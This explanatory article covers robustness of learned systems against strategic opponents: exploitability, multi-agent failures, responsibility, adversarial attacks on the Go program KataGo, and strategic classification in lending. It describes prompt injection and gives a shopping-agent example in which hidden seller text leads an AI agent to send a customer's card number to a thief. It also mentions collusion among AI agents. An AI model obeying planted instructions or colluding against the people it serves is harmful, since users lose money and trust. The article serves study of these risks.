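# AI Systems Facing Strategic Opponents: Robustness, and Who Is Responsible for the Harm

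## Strategic opponents, learned systems and the meanings of responsibility

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from practice, rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include spam filters, credit-scoring models, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. Many of these systems face strategic agents, which are people, firms or other programs that choose their actions in view of how others will respond. A spammer rewrites a message until it gets past the filter. A borrower who learns which figures raise a credit score has a reason to improve them, whether or not this makes the loan safer. Such cases involve an incentive conflict, in which one side gains by acting in a way that harms the other or a third party.

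The technical question is how well a trained system works when someone has a motive to make it fail. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. There is also a moral and legal question about who should be held responsible when harm results from interactions among several programs and the people behind them.

### Average results and the worst opponent

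Engineers usually judge a learned system by its average result over a sample of cases. This is sensible for a weather model because nobody can arrange the weather to make the model wrong. The average stops being informative when somebody can choose the cases. An opponent who adapts looks for a situation in which the system does badly and creates it repeatedly, so a weakness that barely lowered the average in the sample can decide every encounter.

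Take a program that plays rock-paper-scissors and chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. The winner of each round takes one point from the loser. Against a player who picks at random the program breaks even, and a test of any length against such players would show nothing wrong with it. An opponent who has noticed the extra rock does better:

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average gain per round |
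|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Over a thousand rounds the paper player can expect to be 100 points up.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the best response to a policy is the policy that earns the most against it (here, always paper). Exploitability measures how much more a best-responding opponent can win from a policy than from an optimal one. The optimal policy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each throw a third of the time. No opponent can win anything from it on average, so the program's exploitability is 0.1 points per round. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) write the shortfall of a policy π as v* − v(π, b(π)), where b(π) is the best response to π and v* is the value of the game, which is what an optimal policy secures against its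 worst opponent. They then average the shortfall over the two players' seats.

Ranking programs by average score can give a different order from ranking them by exploitability, which is how much each loses to its worst opponent. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured both for 43 programs from old programming competitions, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Against the pool, a program named Phasenbott won an average of 232 points per match and another named Biopic won 196. But Phasenbott lost 112 points to its worst opponent, while Biopic lost only 37. Those opponents all came from the pool. When the researchers trained new attackers against each program separately, the average loss to the worst opponent rose from 316 points to 420, so testing only within the pool had underestimated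 how exploitable the programs were.

Timbers and colleagues used a standard trial-and-error method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game. The agent lost 0.72 per game to a program that approximates optimal play. That loss understates its weakness, because the true best response would win about 2.39 per game against it, slightly more than against a player who acts at random.

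Exploitability is also an incomplete measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, even though the first is clearly better. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it wins. In large games such as Go, which has roughly 10^170 decision points, nobody can compute the best response, so researchers have to train an attacker and see how far it gets. This can prove that a program has a weakness, but a failed attack is little evidence that it has none. The Go program KataGo had an excellent match record when researchers found that much weaker programs could beat it.

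Such attacks are feasible because the attacker can treat a policy that no longer changes as part of the environment and practise against it.

This puts many deployed systems in what economists call a Stackelberg, or leader and follower, game, in which one side commits to a rule and the other sees it before responding. Going first can be an advantage. Suppose a transit company announces that it will check one rider in ten, with a fare of 3 dollars and a fine of 60. Riding without a ticket now costs 6 dollars on average, so a rider who cares only about money buys the ticket. If the company instead decided each morning whether to check, it would cut inspections to save money whenever everyone had paid, and riders who foresaw this would stop paying. Commitment prevents this, but it helps only if the rule is a good one. A player who commits to equal odds in rock-paper-scissors loses nothing by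 announcing them, so long as the next throw stays secret, but an opponent can consistently profit from the 40-30-30 program.

### Where the equilibrium guarantee ends

A natural defence is to play an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. So if A and B are at an equilibrium and B switches to another policy, B cannot gain and A cannot end up worse off. This holds whatever B's new policy, skill or motives. *Student of Games* (2021) calls this guarantee "perfect defence" and adds that if such a game has several equilibria, a player can take its part from any of them and keep the guarantee.

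Choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal odds guarantees only that a player won't lose on average. The player also won't win on average, even against an opponent that plays rock every time. In the pool that Lanctot and colleagues studied, the best program won 288 points per match by predicting its opponents. But most programs that try to do this have patterns in their own play that others can predict.

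In a general-sum game, where both sides can gain or both can lose, the argument fails at its second step, because B's switch may bring B no benefit and still badly hurt A. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) uses the textbook case Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Going to either event together is an equilibrium. If each person follows a different equilibrium, they spend the evening apart, even though neither has played badly by the usual definition.

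The same problem arises with more than two players, even when the payoffs sum to zero. In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, they get nothing. Otherwise, the two in the majority get half a point each and the third player loses a point. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. A program trained to choose 0 loses a point every round against two opponents who have settled on 1, even though neither is attacking it. Choosing by coin toss would only halve its average loss. The program can do as well as the others in this game by watching and copying them, but Ge and colleagues prove that this kind of solution works in general only if all the opponents use the same policy and do not adapt too freely. If either condition fails, there are games in which no policy secures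 an equal share.

The two exceptions can be treated as one because, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes, any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if one adds a dummy player who makes no moves and absorbs the surplus. Outside two-player zero-sum games, equilibria are also hard to find, and the traditional definition of exploitability does not apply, as *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) points out. Go and two-player poker are two-player zero-sum games, but markets and roads are not, which is a large part of why a defence that works in a board game may guarantee little elsewhere.

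### How dealings between several agents go wrong

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) contains an early list of five such failures. In accidental steering, several agents together push a system past a threshold that at least one of them did not foresee. For example, fishing fleets in separate regions each take a catch that looks safe locally, but their combined catch collapses the whole stock. In a coordination failure, agents clash even though their goals are compatible, as when research groups that would all benefit from one another's work spend their effort competing for the same grants.

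The other three on the list involve an opponent and a victim. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent learns how the victim decides and steers towards the cases the victim gets wrong. Manheim's example is a trader who buys in order to set off other traders' programs, then profits from the price movement they cause. Input spoofing and filtering means feeding the victim false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hiding true evidence from it. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer or data the victim depends on and directly changes the victim's goal or output. Manheim traces all five to the simplified model of the world that every agent works from, which tends to leave out what other agents will do.

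Language models have since made spoofed input harder to distinguish from goal co-option. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so an attacker can try to place text in that material that the model will treat as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the computer, and a hidden line on a web page may be enough.

Manheim sorted failures by the kind of error in one agent's model of the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts them by the agents' objectives and whether people want the agents to cooperate. One of its categories, miscoordination, covers failures among agents with the same goal. The researchers adapted two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to different driving conventions. One copy yielded to emergency vehicles by moving right,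 the other by moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unadapted models. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to prevent much of this kind of failure.

They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may make matters worse. They define conflict as any outcome among agents with partly opposed goals that could be better for some without being worse for others. They cite the GovSim test, in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best of the 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, for instance between sellers who keep prices high at their customers' expense.

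Hammond and colleagues add seven conditions that make such failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, difficulty in making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and weak security between agents. Plain attacks fall under the last condition, so their scheme is best used alongside Manheim's. Their scheme also makes clear, where a list of attacks might not, that an agent may do exactly what its principal (the person or firm it acts for) wants and still take part in a harmful outcome. This can happen because the principals want different things, and making each agent obedient does not resolve that conflict.

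### Four senses of responsibility

When harm results, "who is responsible?" can mean at least four things. Someone may have caused the harm, in that their action made a difference to it. Someone may deserve blame for it, given what they could have known and done. Someone may owe compensation, which is the usual form of legal liability. And someone may have a duty to prevent it. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* separates retrospective responsibility, for what has already happened, from prospective responsibility, which concerns duties about the future.

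The four kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. Suppose a customer lets an AI shopping agent use her card. A dishonest seller has hidden an instruction in his product page. The agent follows it and sends him the card number, which he uses to steal 500 dollars. The agent's message caused the loss, since without it the money would still be there. The seller deserves the blame. If the customer's card contract promises refunds for fraud, the bank owes her the money. The duty to prevent the next such theft rests most plausibly with the agent's developer, which could have denied the agent access to the card number.

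*Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) reports three conditions from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees for holding an agent responsible. The agent must act autonomously and intentionally and be able to tell right from wrong; its action must have contributed causally to the outcome; and it must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The shopping agent's action clearly contributed to the outcome, but it is doubtful at best that the agent meets the first condition. Ignorance can also excuse an agent, though less readily if it had a fair chance to find out. The developer may not have this excuse. *The Food Warden*, a study of safety duties in synthetic biology, describes a common view that blame requires wrongdoing, which can include neglecting a forward-looking responsibility. On this view, a developer that knew about prompt injection and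 did nothing would share the blame with the thief.

The problem of many hands is a situation in which one can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual in it responsible. This definition comes from Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors, whose book Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* discusses.

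Dastani and Yazdanpanah describe two driverless cars, blue and red, approaching an intersection where a pedestrian, Alice, is in the way. A building hides her from blue. Red has a clear view and could warn blue but does not, and blue turns and hits her. Blue knew of no reason to stop, and red could not have braked for blue. Neither car alone could have guaranteed Alice's safety, but the two together could have, so some of the accounts that Dastani and Yazdanpanah review hold the pair responsible. Formulas for degrees of responsibility, such as one that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004, would give each car a degree of one half, regardless of what it knew.

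Neither verdict seems quite right. Red was also heading towards a pedestrian in plain view and gave no warning, and a human driver who did that would not escape blame by pointing out that the other driver might have ignored a warning. Perhaps it is too strict to ask whether one party alone could have prevented the harm. But a looser test could cover almost everyone connected to an accident, because the maker of either car, the owner of the building and the authority that runs the intersection could all have done something to make it less likely. Each of them can also easily leave the duty to prevent the next collision to the others. For example, a warning system in red costs red's maker money but mostly protects people from blue.

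## Go programs that lose to much weaker opponents

Even in Go, strength alone has not protected learned systems from an opponent who adapts. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an unexploitable policy exists, and the leading programs have played better than any human for years. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, although the attacker itself lost to a human novice. Such an attacker is called an adversarial policy. It is trained to make one particular opponent fail and may learn very little else about the game.

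In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

### How the attacker learned

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo usually runs a tree search, in which it follows promising sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and favours the first move it explored most. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined for one move. Wang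 and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays at the level of a weak professional, and that beyond 128 visits it is better than any human.

The attacker had gray-box access, meaning it could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but could not see the network's weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any player. KataGo's network stayed fixed throughout.

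In ordinary self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker only on its own moves, because otherwise it would have learned to play like KataGo. They also changed the tree search. A normal search assumes that the opponent would choose moves as the searcher would, which is reasonable in self-play but not against KataGo. In the modified search, the attacker chose KataGo's moves by sampling from KataGo's own network.

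The faster version models KataGo as moving without searching, so it underestimates the real opponent. A more accurate version reruns KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns, but the computation it needs grows in proportion to the size of that search. The faster version was good enough for most purposes. The attacker did best when its own search used between 128 and 600 visits, and looking further ahead did not help.

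An untrained attacker would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo and learned little. So Wang and colleagues first trained their attacker against an early saved version of KataGo and switched to a later version each time the attacker won more than half its games. Once it was beating the newest network, they raised KataGo's search in steps from one visit to 131,072.

Training the attacker took about 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881 days on the same measure, so the attacker needed at most 14% as much compute. Its network had 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40, and it trained on about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. It needed less training because it only had to find one mistake that KataGo would repeat, and could ignore most of what makes a strong player. Much of the compute went to running KataGo with heavy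 search late in the training. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against a version of KataGo with 4,096 visits.

### Two ways to lose a won game

The first attack that Wang and colleagues found exploits the end of the game. The attacker secures one corner and scatters stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were lost, remove them and give KataGo the win. The rules for computer play don't include this step, and KataGo gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. KataGo could have won by capturing those stones, but it passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead.

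This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by 86. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, or 88% if it used the compute-intensive model of KataGo's search. Just 32 visits were enough to stop the attack.

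KataGo's loss seems to be more than a technicality. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo had trained under these rules more often than under any others, that its network receives the rules as part of its input, and that they had switched off its options for human-style endings. Still, the loss can look like a technicality, which explains why the result impressed Go players less than the researchers.

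The objection doesn't apply to the second attack. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had a useful move to make, and the first attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patch also created a new weakness, because in some standoffs whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that can't pass has to move. The team then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it learned a quite different strategy, which they call the cyclic attack.

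The attacker begins by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker builds a wall around the outside of the ring. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides, and the attacker captures all of it by filling the last empty points next to it, which decides the game.

KataGo has plenty of time to save its ring of stones, usually by capturing the attacker's small, weak group in the middle. In one game that Wang and colleagues examined in detail, the attacker set up the inner group at move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring at any point up to move 189, with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often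 drops sharply only one move before the capture.

More search makes the attack less reliable without stopping it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the cyclic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. More search does help somewhat as a defence. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. However, an attacker with more training against heavy search set longer traps, increasing the average gap between KataGo's last chance and the capture from 6.4 moves to 8.4. Wang and colleagues took five of these last-chance positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits,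 and it chose a losing move in all five even when given a billion visits in each.

The attack also wins some games against programs it wasn't trained against. Without any adjustment, it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play above human level. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the attacker was still choosing moves as if its opponent were KataGo.

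People can use the trick better than the attacker can. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games on a public server against the strongest program available there, a version of KataGo unconnected to the team. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional could expect to beat anyone. Other players have since repeated the trick against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. When Wang and colleagues let the public play the attacker for a month, it ranked as a beginner. So amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs.

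### Why self-play left the gap

In theory, playing against oneself should remove such weaknesses. The classic version is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. Each player repeatedly works out a best response to the average of the other's past play. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit.

KataGo's training resembles this only loosely. It never computes a true best response, and it plays against something close to its current self. It can train on only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, so it mostly learns about those that tend to arise when two copies of KataGo play each other. Wu suggested to Wang and colleagues that programs like KataGo have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves, and that such groups are normally very rare.

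Ring-shaped groups are rare, but KataGo played tens of millions of games and might still have learned to judge them. However, self-play corrects a wrong estimate only when a player exploits it. Suppose the network wrongly rates a surrounded ring as safe. One copy of KataGo would have to attack the ring to reveal the mistake, but that copy uses the same network to choose its moves. The network rates the attack as hopeless, so the search barely explores it, and the ring survives. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) similarly suggests that an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. This is the most plausible explanation so far, though nobody has proved it.

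Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one position and left it open in the other. The clearest differences appeared in a few channels of one layer, and later training on ring positions changed mostly the same channels. A developer can learn from this roughly where the mistake arises, but not why the network made it.

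A more empirical argument also suggested that strong programs would be safe. In 2020, Wojciech Czarnecki and co-workers argued that in real games like Go, rock-paper-scissors patterns become rarer as the players get stronger. That may still be true among players who are all trying to play well. But the cyclic attacker is a poor player by every ordinary measure, so a comparison among strong players would not have included it.

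### Three defences, and new attacks on each

From December 2022, Wu had 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He later added examples that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This is a mild form of adversarial training, in which a system trains on attacks against it so that it learns to withstand them. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo with only 32 visits.

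Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker for another 1,155 V100-days against the improved KataGo. The attacker began winning again, taking 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues, an overlapping team, also beat later networks that had received more than twice as much of this defensive training.

One of the attackers found an entirely new weakness, called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently to capture one back. Go forbids repeating an earlier board position, and the attacker has arranged the board so that this rule prevents the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost then survives. KataGo's network receives a marker for every move that the repetition rule forbids, so its input included the information needed to avoid the mistake.

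Tseng and colleagues built their own defence by training KataGo against the original attacker, training the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeating this for nine rounds. In each round the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The defender soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it had trained on. They then tested the final defender against the last attacker and against a new one that had never played the intermediate versions.

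For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, and Wu had suggested that this could explain the trouble with large rings. The transformer program reached roughly the level of top humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After some further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

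| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
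| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, last in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker from which the new one started. With the same accounting and a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, the original attack used 10% of that compute. The figure for the transformer looks odd because that program had very little training. The extra training needed to beat it took less compute than training the program itself.

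Tseng and colleagues draw some hope from how easily the defenders learned. Any fixed attack takes relatively little compute to defend against. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. If researchers could produce new attacks with less compute, they could train a program on a very large collection, and attackers might eventually be unable to find new ones. Wang and colleagues had also found that beating a defended KataGo took more compute per percentage point than beating an undefended one.

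The evidence since then gives this hope mixed support. The fresh attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and more training did not help it. The original attacker had moved from low to high search with little trouble, so the defence had made that step harder. On the other hand, while KataGo's hand-written positions accumulated for another year after May 2023, the win rate of the best new attack at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%, and the last attacker used less compute than the one before it. Each of these results comes from a single training run, and a better attack method may explain part of the rise, but they show no sign that attackers are running out of ideas.

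More worryingly, the defended programs seem to have learned little from each example. Almost all the successful new attacks are cyclic. They differ in the size and place of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it, and a person who has understood one can easily defend against the rest. Tseng and colleagues formalize this standard by calling a program human-robust if there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill could take over, without hindsight, and consistently do much better. None of the defended programs meets it, because an ordinary player would capture the stones inside the ring.

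The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site has since added stronger ones, including two from outside contributors in March and April 2026. Their higher ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so they are weak evidence of how the new networks would do against an opponent that plays like the cyclic attacker.

A much-publicised match in July 2026 doesn't settle the matter either, because it measured KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. But he started each game with two extra stones, and in the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided fights. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that humans cannot beat AI in an even game. Pelrine, who is much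 weaker than Shin at ordinary Go, had already beaten a version of KataGo after giving it nine extra stones.

### Training for the worst opponent

Worst-case training aims to maximize a policy π's average result v(π, σ) against its most damaging opponent σ, which is written max over π of min over σ of v(π, σ). Adversarial training replaces the inner minimum with π's average result against the best attacker the researchers have managed to train.

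If that attacker gets stuck, the defence looks better than it is. This happened in rounds five, six and eight of the nine-round experiment, where the attackers did rather badly against the defenders of their own rounds. But the final attacker beat all of those defenders, even when they used a lot of search.

Training only against the latest attacker can also lead a defender back to a strategy that has already lost. In rock-paper-scissors, a defender that plays rock loses to an attacker that has learned paper, so it switches to scissors. The next attacker learns rock, the defender switches to paper, the next attacker learns scissors, and the defender returns to rock.

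The double oracle method prevents this by keeping every policy found so far. Each side has a list of policies, which can start with just one. The method computes an equilibrium of the small game in which players may use only the policies on their lists. It then searches all possible policies for each side's best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture, and adds that response to that side's list. It repeats these steps until neither best response earns more than the equilibrium does. The equilibrium of the small game is then also an equilibrium of the full game.

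Suppose both lists contain only rock. The best response is paper, so paper goes on both lists. With rock and paper available, both sides choose paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once all three are on the lists, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response does better against it.

Marc Lanctot and co-workers introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017. The method follows the same steps but uses trial-and-error training to find an approximate best response. This makes it usable for games as large as Go, but the final mixture is not guaranteed to be an equilibrium.

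Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might discover the cyclic attack by itself and train the Go program to resist it. They say the same of DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego by a method that aims directly at an equilibrium. Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's, so size alone does not rule this out. But they tested neither method, and their own results give some reason to doubt training against a growing population of opponents, as PSRO does. The nine-round defender trained on games from all the earlier rounds and beat every earlier attacker. It had a population to train against, although no equilibrium calculation decided how often it met each member. The problem was that all nine attackers descended from the same cyclic attacker and kept using versions of the same trick.

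One way to get more variety is to search for situations instead of opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which collects many different game situations in which a policy makes mistakes. It doesn't train an attacker, which makes it faster than the methods used against KataGo, and it works with any program design. A companion method, MAESTRO, trains more robust two-player agents by choosing their opponents and environments together to find combinations that are hard for them.

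All these methods assume that the opponent wants to win. Plain adversarial training goes wrong when agents are supposed to cooperate. If two robot cooks share a score for every meal they serve, for example, an adversary trying to lower that score would stand in the kitchen doorway and let nobody through. The other cook can do nothing about this, so it learns nothing from it. Researchers call the adversary's behaviour self-sabotage because it ruins its own score too.

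Rational policy gradient, a method from November 2025, deals with this by requiring the adversary to stay rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to some partner it could have had. This rules out blocking the doorway, which isn't a sensible response to any partner. The adversary can still put the plates on the left if its usual partner looks for them there, and a cook who expects them on the right can learn from the confusion. The method therefore directs the search towards conflicting habits, like the clash between driving conventions that Hammond and colleagues produced with two language models.

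Requiring the adversary to stay rational has a drawback, because real teams sometimes contain a broken or hostile member. A rational adversary will seldom imitate a robot whose wheels have jammed in a doorway, for example. A developer who worries about such a teammate has to include it in training separately, and choose failures that the rest of the team can do something about, such as a blocked doorway with a second door nearby.

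### A loss within the rules

Every move in these attacks is legal, and Go players are supposed to capture stones that an opponent has failed to protect. So the attacker causes KataGo's defeat but does not wrong KataGo's side, which bears the loss. By contrast, a seller who plants hidden instructions for a shopping agent cannot claim that the customer agreed to rules that allow this.

Wu, KataGo's developer, was in the best position to prevent the losses, but it is hard to blame him. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. After they gave Wu their game records, he changed KataGo's training, and in February 2024 he added positions from two of the later attacks. That training depends on computing power from volunteers, and an attacker can still win by finding a single trick it missed.

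A stronger defence would also have had drawbacks for KataGo's users. In games at 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo that the nine-round defender started from won 66% of the time against the defender. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength to gain robustness, but most people who download a Go program want it to play well against ordinary opponents. The patch against early passing makes KataGo play on long after the result is clear, which human opponents find frustrating.

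It may be reasonable to leave a known weakness partly unfixed in a free program if the only harm is that somebody loses a game. Players who never play against KataGo but use it to review their own games, as many do, may have the best grounds for complaint. If one of those games contains a large ring of stones, KataGo may rate a lost position as a near-certain win.

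## Loan applicants who adapt to a scoring rule

Lending differs from Go in that both sides can gain. A repaid loan benefits both borrower and lender, so the lender wants to approve sound applicants, and only some applicants have a reason to mislead it. But the lender can't tell which applicants those are, and any rule it uses to sort applicants gives all of them a reason to look like good borrowers. In Kenya, "digital credit" apps decide on small loans using records of how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report of a fraudster who tested one lender's rule for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked it out, and took $30,000 in a day.

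### A published pass mark

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a leader-follower game. The lender, called Jury, first publishes a rule f. The applicant, called Contestant, has features x, such as income and past repayments, and can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′) before the lender applies the rule. The applicant chooses the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f(x′) is what the decision is worth to him. The lender expects this and looks for the rule that will still classify people correctly by their original features.

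Suppose that people with an honest score of 60 or more are safe borrowers, so the lender sets the pass mark at 60. A loan is worth 10 to any applicant, and each extra point costs 1 without making the applicant safer. Someone on 50 can spend 10 to reach the mark and break even, so if people who would break even go ahead, everyone from 50 up now passes. The lender can correct this by raising the mark to 70. Then only people from 60 up will pass, and they are the people the lender wanted. However, a qualified applicant on 60 must now spend 10 to get a loan worth 10, which leaves her no better off than if she had been refused.

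With one applicant at each whole score, the results are as follows:

| Pass mark | Unqualified people who pass | Spent by unqualified people | Spent by qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Applicants waste 55 in total at every one of these marks. Raising the mark only moves the waste from people who should not get a loan to people who should. Smitha Milli and three co-authors named this problem in the title of their 2019 paper, *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. A lender that counts only its own mistakes would choose a mark of 70, because it bears none of the 55.

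The burden also falls unequally if points are harder for some people to gain. Suppose gaining a point is twice as hard for a second group, perhaps because its members have less free time or nobody to advise them, so they can add at most five points. With the mark at 70, the qualified members on 60 to 64 go without a loan. A mark of 65 would be right for this group, but it would let in unqualified members of the first group on 55 to 59. No single mark suits both groups, and the lender usually can't see how hard it is for each applicant to gain a point. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan studied such differences in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019).

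Real scoring rules use many features, which makes the best rule hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the lowest possible error for one natural family of cost functions. In general the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient method can always find even a rule that no small change would improve, given a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

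### Gaming a measure or improving what it measures

In the example, extra points are worthless to the lender, which isn't always realistic. Suppose the applicant with 50 points gains ten more by paying off an old debt, and is then as safe a borrower as someone who had 60 all along. The lender should be glad to pass her, and raising the pass mark from 60 to 70 would be a mistake. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of their study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight cite work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan for the similar case of an exam, which can lead students to study and so learn the subject.

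A lender's past records may not show whether rewarding a behavior would make applicants more likely to repay. Suppose people who pay their electricity bill early default less often. Paying early might save them late charges and leave them more money for the loan, or careful people might simply do both things. The correlation in the records looks the same either way. If the lender starts rewarding early payment, it gets better borrowers in the first case, but in the second it gets careless borrowers who pay early until the loan comes through. To choose a good rule, the lender has to know what causes repayment, a point John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt make in the title of their 2020 paper, *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Finding out requires an experiment or some other causal evidence.

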